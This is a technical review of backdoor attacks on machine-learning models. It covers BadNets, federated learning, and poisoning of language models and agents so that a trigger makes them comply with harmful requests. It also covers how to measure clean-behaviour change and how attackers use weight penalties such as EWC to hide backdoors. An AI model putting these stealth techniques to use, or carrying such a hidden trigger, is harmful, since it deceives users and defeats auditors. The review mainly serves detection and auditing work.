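# Backdoor attacks designed to leave clean behaviour unchanged

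## Backdoors and the damage they can do to normal behaviour

A backdoor (sometimes called a trojan) is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a pattern, phrase or condition that the attacker chose in advance. On a clean input, which has no trigger, the model is supposed to behave like the clean model, the version before tampering. For example, a backdoored road-sign classifier might read ordinary signs correctly and mistake a stop sign for a speed limit only when someone has stuck a yellow square on it.

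A backdoored model rarely behaves exactly like its clean counterpart on clean inputs. Teaching a network a second behaviour means changing the same weights that produce the first, which usually shifts the first a little. These shifts are called side effects or collateral damage. They can reveal a backdoor, so attackers have put a lot of thought into reducing them. Anyone judging a claim that a model's clean behaviour is unchanged needs to know where side effects come from and what an attacker must control to suppress them.

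### The BadNets experiments

Most later work builds on *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a user who cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture, holds back some labelled examples, and accepts the returned model only if its accuracy on those examples reaches a target. Because the architecture is fixed, a dishonest trainer cannot add a separate network to detect the trigger and has to fit the backdoor into the weights of the network the user asked for.

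Their first test used small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which an honestly trained network was 99.5% accurate. They copied some of the training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and retrained the network. They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs it fell. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, was at least 99.91%.

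In the harder road-sign task, the network had to find signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. When the sticker showed a bomb, the network classified 94.2% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, a drop a user might well accept, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. When the sticker showed a flower, average clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.2%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 points. In every version, accuracy on clean images fell most for the attacker's target class.

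In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues concluded from the digit results that validation testing cannot detect the attack. That seems right for the digits, but validation testing would miss the bomb sticker attack only if the user looked at nothing beyond the average.

### Two losses, one set of weights

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the model's answers are far from the desired ones. In its basic form a backdoor attack adds a second loss to the first:

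total loss = α₀ × (loss on clean inputs) + α₁ × (loss on triggered inputs)

The two α's set how much each part counts. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes this as training one model for two conflicting tasks. A backdoored model has to use a single output layer for both tasks, whereas ordinary multi-task learning gives each task its own.

A small example shows how lowering the second loss can raise the first. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible output. Suppose a clean stop sign gets logits of 3 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning". The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, which gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the desired label's probability, here 0.17. Before the attack, adding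 the sticker doesn't change the logits, but the attacker's desired label is "speed limit", so the loss on the triggered sign is 2.17. With both α's set to 1, the total loss is 2.34.

Suppose that after training the triggered sign gets logits of 0, 4 and 0, for a loss of 0.04, and the clean sign's logits have shifted to 2, 1 and 0, for a loss of 0.41. The total loss has dropped to about 0.44, so the attack has done very well by the attacker's objective, but the loss on the clean sign has more than doubled. The network still classifies the clean sign as "stop", so clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs the model gets right, has not changed.

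KL divergence measures the difference that accuracy does not, because it compares the probabilities the two models give to every label. It is the sum, over all labels, of the clean model's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the clean model's probability to the backdoored model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and about 0.08 for the clean stop sign in the example.

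How much a backdoor has to change clean behaviour depends partly on the trigger. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner of the digit images is always dark. If each logit were a weighted sum of pixel values, the attacker could put any weight on a pixel in that corner without affecting clean images, because its value in them is zero. If one clean image in twenty had that pixel lit, with a value of 1, raising its weight for the target label by 10 would add 10 to that label's logit on those images. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, make the same point for logistic regression, a simple one-layer classifier, where a strong enough trigger placed on features that hardly vary, such as a blank corner or a rare word, needs only a small change in the weights. Deeper networks share their early layers between everything they do, so the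 backdoor is less neatly separated from normal behaviour, although Gu and colleagues found filters in the digit network that responded specifically to the trigger.

Some triggers occur naturally in ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a model so that it classed any film review containing a certain name as positive. A scathing review that contains the name is both a normal input and a triggered one. The normal training loss is lowest when the model labels it negative and the backdoor loss is lowest when the model labels it positive, so no setting of the weights can minimise both. Such an attack can keep its side effects low only if the trigger appears in a small fraction of ordinary inputs.

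The attacker's supply of clean data matters at least as much, because the first loss covers only the clean inputs the attacker actually has. Many attackers begin with a finished model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data, much as a shop might take a general image classifier and train it a little further on photographs of its own stock. Zhang and colleagues did this with only a sliver of the original training data:

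| Task | Clean data available | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 640 images | 94.72% | 93.58% | 97.63% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (more varied photos) | 640 images | 66.27% | 53.39% | 90.05% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 64 sentences | 93.59% | 78.91% | 99.96% |

With the full CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy after the attack was 94.79%, slightly above the clean model's. Some of the 15-point drop on film reviews may come from overfitting to 64 sentences, which would have happened even without a backdoor, but an auditor would see the same drop whatever its cause.

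An attacker who has the clean model can get more out of scarce data through distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. For the clean stop sign above, the attacker would train the backdoored model to match the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, which carry more information than the label "stop". An anchoring loss works similarly by penalising changes in the logits on clean inputs. Both methods need a clean model, which many attackers do not have.

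### What the attacker controls

In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes between control of the training data, the model and the source code. An attacker's options for limiting a backdoor's side effects depend on which of these they control.

| Attacker controls | Can add a penalty to training? | Can edit weights? | Has a clean model to compare with? |
|---|---|---|---|
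| Some training data | No | No | At most a public base model |
| The whole training process | Yes | Yes | Yes, by training or downloading one |
| Only the code that computes the loss | Yes, without seeing the result | No | No |
| The finished weights | Only with data to fine-tune on | Yes | Yes |
| One device in federated learning | Yes, in its own training | Yes, in its own update | The latest shared model |

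An attacker who can only add documents to the training text has the least access, but can still plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding a fixed number of poisoned documents to the training text. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a real attack of this kind, nobody could compare the poisoned model with a clean version, because none would have been trained.

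In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They paired every harmful question containing the trigger with a harmful question without it, which the model was meant to refuse. The resulting models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and when the input contained a near-trigger, which resembles the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. Their scores on standard language benchmarks stayed close to those of a model fine-tuned without the poison.

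The dishonest trainer in the BadNets experiments can try many penalties and keep the model that looks cleanest. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied an attacker who contributes malicious code to a library that other people use for training. The code can add any term to the loss, but the attacker never sees the data or the finished model, and so cannot tune the loss coefficients (the α's) by trial and error. The code therefore chooses them during training. It computes the gradient of each loss, then picks the non-negative α's, summing to one, that make the combined gradient as small as possible. This keeps either task from dominating the other.

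An attacker who edits the weights of a trained model has the clean model but often very little data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes manual edits to image classifiers, made with only 50 to 250 samples and none of the original training data. The edits reached an attack success rate of at least 96% and lowered accuracy by less than 3%. The attacker in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) has no clean data, only a few samples of the faces to be misrecognised, and can change only the last layer.

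In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, phones might train a model to improve a keyboard's next-word suggestions. In each round, a server sends the current model to a selection of phones, each phone trains it on what its owner has typed, and the server averages the changes the phones send back. Suppose ten phones take part and one of the model's weights is 0.50. Nine phones send back an increase of 0.01, and a compromised phone sends back an increase of 1.00. The average increase is 0.109, of which the compromised phone contributes 0.100, a tenth of the change it sent.

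In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues overcame this dilution by scaling up the malicious update so that it survived the averaging. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, they needed only 8 compromised participants to reach 50% success on the backdoor task, compared with 400 when they only poisoned the training data. However, the attacker cannot control what the other phones do next. NIST more recently concluded that most such backdoors fade unless the compromised devices keep taking part, and that they last longer in parameters that normal training rarely changes.

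### Why both sides build them

An attacker wants few side effects mostly so that the user will accept the model. In BadNets, the user rejects any model below a target accuracy, and the attacker does not know which examples the user will test on. Damage to any part of normal behaviour is therefore a risk, even if the attacker's own tests find no problem. A user who complains of odd errors months later may also prompt someone to inspect the model.

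Defenders also build models with hard-to-detect backdoors, to test and train detectors, which are methods that judge whether a model contains a backdoor. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition for which the organisers trained thousands of small image classifiers, some clean and some backdoored. Detectors were already doing well on the standard attacks, often with an AUROC above 90%. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 50% is chance.) But few people had tested them on backdoors designed to be hard to find, so the organisers fine-tuned backdoors into clean networks, using extra losses to keep the results similar to clean networks. They acknowledged that publishing harder attacks carries some risk, but argued that if undetectable backdoors are possible, defenders are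 better off knowing it. They also kept the work to toy models. Harder examples are useful for training too, because many detectors learn from example models, and one trained only on obvious backdoors is poorly prepared for subtle ones.

### Strength, persistence and side effects

Another BadNets experiment shows a trade-off attackers face. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor survived but was weaker, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. In a further test, they multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor k before retraining.

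With k = 10, accuracy fell to 49.7% on triggered signs and 71.3% on clean ones. With k = 20 it was 45.1% and 68.3%, and with k = 100 it was 30.8% and 59.4%. The attacker wants low accuracy on triggered signs, but each increase in k that lowered it also lowered accuracy on clean signs. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy at k = 20, but their figures show a drop of 6.6 percentage points from the unamplified backdoored network, or 4.4 from an honestly trained one.

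A backdoor of this kind has to be judged on its trigger strength, persistence and detectable side effects together. Trigger strength is how reliably the trigger works, usually reported as the ASR. Persistence is how well the backdoor survives later training that the attacker does not control, and a high ASR at release is a poor guide to it. Souly and colleagues made several backdoors with near-perfect ASR, continued training on clean text, and found that the backdoors decayed at different rates. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but ended up higher. Detectable side effects are the changes on clean inputs that someone with a given amount of data and a given degree of access to the model could find.

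## How to measure whether clean behaviour has changed

Researchers often judge side effects by average scores alone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a stealthy backdoor as one that leaves clean accuracy unchanged. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) measured damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found that scores generally stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's 0.46. However, two models can get the same average score by answering different questions correctly.

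### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose a clean model and a backdoored model each classify 940 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. If both get the same 60 inputs wrong, no input has changed between right and wrong. If they get entirely different inputs wrong, the backdoored model has lost 60 right answers and gained 60 others, so 120 inputs have changed while accuracy has stayed at 94%. An auditor who has only the two accuracy figures cannot tell how many inputs changed within that range of 0 to 120. The maximum can be higher for less accurate models. If each gets only 460 of 1,000 right, as a score of 0.46 implies, up to 920 inputs can change.

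Gains and losses tend to cancel in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied language models that had been compressed, for instance by storing each weight in fewer bits. Accuracy mostly moved by 2% or less, yet in some cases 13.6% of answers had switched between right and wrong. A model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more often than right ones. In one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. On a four-option question, a changed wrong answer has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Implanting a backdoor disturbs a model differently from compression, but there is no obvious reason why its gains and losses should not cancel in the same way.

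Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, has the same weakness. It depends on the average log-probability of the correct tokens (words or word fragments), so a drop on some tokens can cancel a rise on others.

### Comparing two models input by input

Zhang and colleagues distinguish global consistency from instance-wise consistency. Clean accuracy or average clean loss can measure global consistency. Instance-wise consistency is how closely the clean and backdoored models agree on each input, and they use five measures of it. In the table, p and s are the clean model's probabilities and logits, an asterisk marks the backdoored model's values, and each sum runs over the possible outputs. The third column applies the formulas to the earlier stop sign, whose logits changed from 3, 1, 0 to 2, 1, 0.

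| Measure | Formula | Stop sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability distance | Σ(p* − p)² | 0.051 | Large relative changes in unlikely outputs |
| Logit distance | Σ(s* − s)² | 1 | Whether the shift affects the probabilities |
| KL divergence | Σ p ln(p / p*) | 0.082 | Much of the growth in outputs the clean model almost never gave |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(p*‖m), where m = ½(p + p*) | 0.022 | Differences in severity among very large changes |
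| Correlation of correctness | (B − A·A*) / √(A(1 − A)·A*(1 − A*)) | Needs many inputs | Changes in confidence, and from one wrong answer to another |

The first four are averages over clean inputs. In the last, A and A* are the two models' accuracies and B is the share of inputs that both get right.

Logit distance can be large even when the model's probabilities haven't changed. For example, adding 5 to all three of the stop sign's logits gives a distance of 75 but changes none of the probabilities. Logit distance and KL divergence can also give different answers about which model has changed more. When Zhang and colleagues backdoored image classifiers using 640 clean images, the logit distance was 1.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos with 100 classes. But KL divergence was almost four times as large on CIFAR-100, at 0.273 compared with 0.071 on CIFAR-10.

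KL divergence from the clean model to the backdoored one weights each output by the clean model's probability, so it is poor at detecting new behaviour. If an output's probability rises from 0.01% to 5%, this divergence is about 0.05, compared with about 0.26 in the other direction. Probability distance is only 0.005. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that KL divergence also has no upper limit, so a few extreme inputs can dominate an average.

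Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with the midpoint between them. It is the same in both directions and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693. Zhang and colleagues report "JS" values as high as 1.6, which is above this limit. Their printed formula averages KL terms without the midpoint, so their values are not comparable with Jensen-Shannon figures from elsewhere.

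The correlation of correctness falls when inputs swap between right and wrong, even if accuracy stays the same. In the example of 940 right answers, it is 1 if no input changes and −0.06 if 120 do. When Zhang and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 training set, their backdoor slightly raised accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.739. From this correlation and the two accuracies, the formula gives an estimate that about 2.6% of images changed between right and wrong. That is roughly 260 images in a test set of 10,000, for a net gain of seven right answers. With only 640 clean images, the correlation was 0.697, which implies about 340 changes.

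Any average can also hide a large change on a few inputs. If a backdoored model matches the clean one on 999 of 1,000 inputs and reverses its answer on the other, all five measures may look excellent. An auditor should look at the inputs with the largest differences as well as the mean.

### Language models

A language model produces a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary for each token it writes. The simplest way to compare two models is to give both the same fixed text and compare their next-token distributions at every position. The formulas above then apply with tokens in place of labels.

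In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) made this comparison for 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Felicio measured the flip rate, which is how often the most likely token changed, and how well other statistics predicted it. The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.18 for the stop sign). Averaged over a text, total variation was close to the flip rate, and the median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05.

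KL divergence is harder to interpret because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in the logits, while the gap between the two leading tokens moves in proportion to that shift. A fourfold reduction in KL divergence therefore only about halves the number of times the top token changes.

Averaging KL divergence over a text also hides whether the change is spread out or concentrated. In a text of 100 tokens, a model with a divergence of 0.01 at every position has the same average as one with a divergence of 1 at a single position, perhaps at the word "not", and zero elsewhere. Felicio found that divergence was concentrated in this way on maths problems and more evenly spread in ordinary prose. When two compressed models came from different base models and texts, and their flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL divergence gave the better score to the one with more flips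 in 11% of cases, while total variation did so in 1%. Comparing KL figures from different papers is therefore unreliable.

Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general, so the flip rate may not be nearly equal to total variation for backdoored models. An auditor who can run both models can count the flips directly, but the count does not show how the flips affect accuracy. Two compressed versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence on a set of maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

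Agreement on the top token is easy to understand, but it misses any change that leaves the top token the same. A token whose probability falls from 90% to 55% is still the top token. This matters when a product samples from the distribution, because the other tokens now appear far more often.

Neither kind of per-token figure describes a whole answer. If each token has a 1% chance of changing, independently of the rest, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of staying unchanged. Felicio found that changes cluster, so more answers would stay unchanged than this calculation suggests. But once one token differs, the two models are continuing different texts, and a comparison on fixed text no longer describes what they do.

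In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) show that a small difference in rounding can change a model's answers. They ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, which round slightly differently, and always chose the most likely token. Depending on the model and task, between 49% and 100% of the answers differed, and in most models the median first difference came 34 to 50 tokens in. On 100 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other, although 19 answers switched between right and wrong: 9 were right only in the first format and 10 only in the second. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was much more accurate, only 2% switched.

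These results also show why a difference in wording should not automatically count as damage. When the Qwen model wrote code, only 26.2% of its programs were identical in both formats, but the programs passed or failed the same tests on 97.6% of problems. Comparisons of whole answers should therefore be based on outcomes, such as the final number, whether the code runs, or whether the model refused.

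An auditor also has to run both models on the same hardware and in the same numerical format, because a single model's outputs can change with either. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of one model's answers to maths problems varied between computing set-ups when it ran in a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

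### The right control

Even harmless fine-tuning changes a model, so comparing a backdoored model with the clean model it was fine-tuned from mixes the effect of the backdoor with the effect of fine-tuning in general. The right control is a copy of the clean model fine-tuned with the same settings and number of examples, but with ordinary examples in place of the poisoned ones.

Suppose the backdoored model disagrees with the original on 50 of 1,000 inputs. If the control disagrees with the original on 45, fine-tuning normally produces a change of about that size. If the control disagrees on only 5, the backdoor probably caused most of the change. Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons lack this control, so they cannot show how much overfitting, rather than the backdoor, lowered their film-review classifier's correctness correlation to 0.350.

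If the poison is present from the start of training, the clean control model also needs to be trained from scratch. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They trained unpoisoned models the same way for comparison. For models with 4 billion parameters, the average benchmark score after the initial training was 58.5% with the poison and 58.3% without. After the final stage, the poisoned agents produced the exact reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. Hu and colleagues conclude that capability tests on clean inputs do not reveal the backdoor. Their results support this for average scores, but they did not report how often the models agreed on individual questions.

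One control run is not enough to measure how much two harmless runs would differ from each other. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed determines them. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the seed, and compared every pair of runs.

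| Task | Average accuracy | Agreement between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another), SuperGLUE version | 69.6% | 71.8% |

On BoolQ, accuracy typically varied by less than a percentage point between seeds, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of questions. A backdoored model that agreed with a harmless control on 95% of BoolQ questions would therefore be within normal variation, while the same agreement on SST-2 would be a reason to look closer. Normal variation between seeds has to be measured with the same model, task and training procedure as the suspected backdoor, and five seeds give only a rough estimate of it.

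If a model differs from the original no more than harmless training runs with different random seeds differ from each other, the amount of change is ordinary, but the changes themselves may still be harmful. For example, if two harmless runs differ on a random 5% of inputs, a model that changed on 5% of inputs would have the same overall agreement even if all of those inputs were dangerous requests it used to refuse.

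### Leakage

A backdoor leaks when its hidden behaviour appears without the trigger, on clean or near-trigger inputs. Leakage is the side effect most likely to expose the backdoor, because users can see the attacker's chosen output without knowing the trigger.

In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured leakage with near-trigger accuracy, the share of texts with a similar-looking phrase on which the model stayed in English. Their "clean accuracy" is the share of untriggered texts on which it did not switch. A clean accuracy of 100% means that the model never switched on those texts, but its English could still have become worse. Papers use the term in more than one sense, so readers need to know which one applies.

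Hu and colleagues tested for leakage by giving their poisoned agents the triggered tasks with the trigger removed or replaced by a neutral identifier. The agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. On a separate set of ordinary command-line requests, the rate was 0.0%. They also gave the triggered tasks to the clean models, which never issued the command. This rules out the possibility that the trigger prompts the command even without poisoning.

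Leakage can be far worse when the hidden behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested five existing attacks on four open language models. They fine-tuned each model on 450 ordinary examples and 50 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. According to a rule-based judge, the poisoned models complied with 82% to 93% of harmful requests without the trigger, while control models fine-tuned only on ordinary examples complied with 3% to 7%. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the figures were 61% to 74% for the poisoned models and 3% to 4% for the controls.

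The results for the simplest of the five attacks on Llama-3-8B, again from the rule-based judge, show what had happened:

| Fine-tuning data | Complies without trigger | Complies with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 6.7% | Not reported |
| Ordinary and triggered harmful examples | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| The same, with added refusals of harmful requests | 7.5% | 82.5% |

The trigger makes almost no difference in the middle row. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's safety behaviour in general, and an ASR of 91.7% reported alone would have looked like a successful backdoor. Kong and colleagues attribute this weakening to the harmful answers in the training data. Fine-tuning a further control model on the same harmful answers without the trigger would test that explanation.

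Adding refusals taught the models to distinguish triggered requests from untriggered ones. Souly and colleagues paired each triggered request with a refused one for the same reason. Across the five attacks and four models, untriggered compliance fell to between 1% and 17%. The trigger usually became less effective too. For one attack on another model, GLM-4-9B, untriggered compliance fell from 91% to 16%, and triggered compliance fell from 90% to 41%. Small differences between these figures mean little, because Kong and colleagues used only 120 test requests, so each one accounts for 0.83 percentage points.

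A general-knowledge exam such as MMLU would be a poor test for this kind of leakage because few of its questions are requests that a safe model should refuse. An auditor has to choose clean inputs that could elicit the suspected behaviour, then measure how often that behaviour appears on clean, near-trigger and triggered inputs in both the suspect model and the control.

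## Penalties on how far the weights move

An attacker who starts from a trained clean model can try to limit side effects by keeping the backdoored weights close to the clean ones. A network whose weights have barely moved often computes nearly the same thing, but the damage from a given amount of movement depends heavily on which weights move.

### Backdoors close to the clean model

Fine-tuned weights tend to stay near their starting point even without a penalty. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into a clean CIFAR-10 classifier using the full training set, the weights ended up 2.1 from where they began, measured by L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A backdoored model trained from random weights ended up 44.1 from the same clean model. Both backdoored models had an attack success rate above 99% and clean accuracy of about 94.7%. Many different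 sets of weights work equally well, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the time needed to reach a set grows exponentially with its distance, so fine-tuning usually settles on one nearby. A large distance does not show that behaviour has changed, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output.

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, tested how little the weights need to move to inject a backdoor. They called this kind of small, deliberate change an adversarial weight perturbation. Their attacker downloads a public model, alters it slightly and posts it on a lookalike website. The attacker also has the training data, adds a triggered copy of every example, and minimises the usual sum of a backdoor loss and a clean loss. Here the clean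 loss measures how much the altered model's predictions differ from the clean model's, and it is multiplied by a penalty strength, λ.

After each training step, a projection keeps every weight within ε of its original value. If a weight was 0.300 in the clean model, ε is 0.01 and a training step moves the weight to 0.325, the projection sets it back to 0.310. The table shows the results for a small CIFAR-10 classifier whose clean accuracy was 91.48% before the attack.

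| Limit on each weight (ε) | L2 distance, relative to the size of the clean weights | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.8% | 86.82% | 18.11% |
| 0.005 | 4.2% | 87.27% | 90.62% |
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 89.76% | 99.78% |
| 0.02 | 8.7% | 90.03% | 99.95% |
| None | 9.1% | 90.21% | 99.98% |

The ASR here includes images that already belonged to the target class, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10%. A limit of 0.01 was enough for a reliable backdoor, but clean accuracy was lowest where the weights had moved least. A film-review classifier also lost more accuracy under a tight limit, falling from 79.96% to 72.76% with ε at 0.005 but only to 79.76% with no limit. At the tightest limit, 0.001, accuracy was 79.60%, but the backdoor did not work, as the ASR was 52%, about what guessing would give. Garg and colleagues suggest that training under a tight limit mostly lowers the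 backdoor loss, while training under a looser limit can find weights that suit both tasks.

Garg and colleagues also varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000 on the film reviews. As λ rose, clean accuracy approached the clean model's and the attack success rate fell. On two other text datasets, several backdoored models were more accurate than the clean ones, possibly because the poisoned training set contained extra copies of target-class examples. They had no control model with the same extra training to check this.

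Zhang and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty in the training loss, equal to λ times the squared L2 distance between the backdoored model's weights and the clean model's. With 640 CIFAR-10 images, the penalty cut the L2 distance from 1.51 to 0.88, but KL divergence from the clean model fell only from 0.071 to 0.063, and the attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 93.5%.

### Why direction matters more than distance

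An L2 penalty treats all weights alike, but the clean loss is much more sensitive to some than to others. Zhang and colleagues derived an approximation that accounts for this. Let δ be the change in the weights and η the poisoning ratio, the number of triggered training examples divided by the number of clean ones. Training on the mixture minimises the clean loss plus η times the backdoor loss.

The clean model sits at a minimum of the clean loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero there. After a small move δ, the gradient is approximately Hδ, where H (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gradient of the backdoor loss stays close to its starting value, g*. Training settles where the two cancel, at Hδ + ηg* = 0, which gives

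δ = −ηH⁻¹g*

The clean loss then rises by about ½δᵀHδ, which equals ½η²g*ᵀH⁻¹g*, and the backdoor loss falls by about ηg*ᵀH⁻¹g*. Halving η therefore halves the fall in backdoor loss but cuts the rise in clean loss to a quarter.

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1, so H = diag(100, 1). The backdoor loss is equally sensitive to both, so g* = (1, 1). With η = 0.1, the formula gives a step that barely moves the first weight. The table compares this step with a plain gradient step, which moves both weights equally and is scaled to give the same first-order fall in the backdoor loss.

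| | Curvature-aware step | Plain gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | (−0.001, −0.1) | (−0.0505, −0.0505) |
| Fall in backdoor loss | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Rise in clean loss | 0.005 | 0.129 |
| L2 distance moved | 0.100 | 0.071 |

The plain step does about 25 times as much damage, but it is the shortest step that achieves this gain, so a penalty on distance alone would favour it. An attacker can avoid this only by also training on clean data or by weighting the penalty.

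A stronger trigger also reduces the rise in clean loss. In the earlier stop-sign example, the backdoor loss had to fall by 2.13. With g* = (1, 1), the formula gives η = 2.1, which means about twice as many triggered examples as clean ones, and the clean loss would rise by about 2.2. If the trigger has ten times the effect, so that g* = (10, 10), η needs to be only 0.021 and the clean loss rises by about 0.022.

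The approximation requires the clean model to be at a minimum of the clean loss, and the step to be small enough that H and g* hardly change along the way. H must also be invertible. Large networks have many directions with almost no curvature, where the formula can give steps too large for the approximation to hold. Zhang and colleagues used a poisoning ratio of 50% in their experiments, so η was not small. A successful attack also brings the backdoor loss close to zero, where its gradient is far from g*. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining which changes do little damage than for predicting how much damage a real backdoor will do. If an attacker has little clean data, an H estimated from a few hundred images may also be inaccurate for the inputs that users care about.

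### Elastic weight consolidation

For a network with 11 million weights, H has 121 trillion entries. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) avoids this by keeping one number per weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed it to let a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. For a backdoor, the old task is the model's normal behaviour:

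total loss = backdoor loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢδᵢ²

Here δᵢ is the change in weight i, and Fᵢ is that weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to weight i, and near a minimum of the loss it approximates the curvature. In the two-weight example, F would be (100, 1), so the penalty for moving the first weight would be 100 times the penalty for moving the second by the same amount.

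EWC works perfectly in that example because the two weights affect the clean loss independently. Suppose instead that H has 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 in the other two. The curvatures are still 100 and 1, but the curvature of 1 is now in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. EWC uses only the diagonal, so it gives both weights the same importance and becomes an ordinary L2 penalty.

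Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks, scrambling the pixels differently for each. A uniform L2 penalty reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task well. EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn new tasks. They then added random noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise of the same size. Noise confined to directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher matrix should have had no effect, but it did as much harm as the concentrated noise. EWC can therefore leave important weights unprotected.

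More recent work on ordinary continual learning supports the basic method. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that weighting the penalty by importance worked significantly better than using an unweighted penalty.

The evidence on backdoors is weaker. Zhang and colleagues included EWC in their comparison of penalties, but they first rescaled the Fisher values to sum to one, multiplied them by 0.9 and added 0.1 to each. In a network with 20 million weights, the rescaled values average one 20-millionth, so the added 0.1 is far larger than almost all of them. If their code follows the printed formula, their version of EWC was close to a weak L2 penalty, and its results provide little evidence about weighting by curvature.

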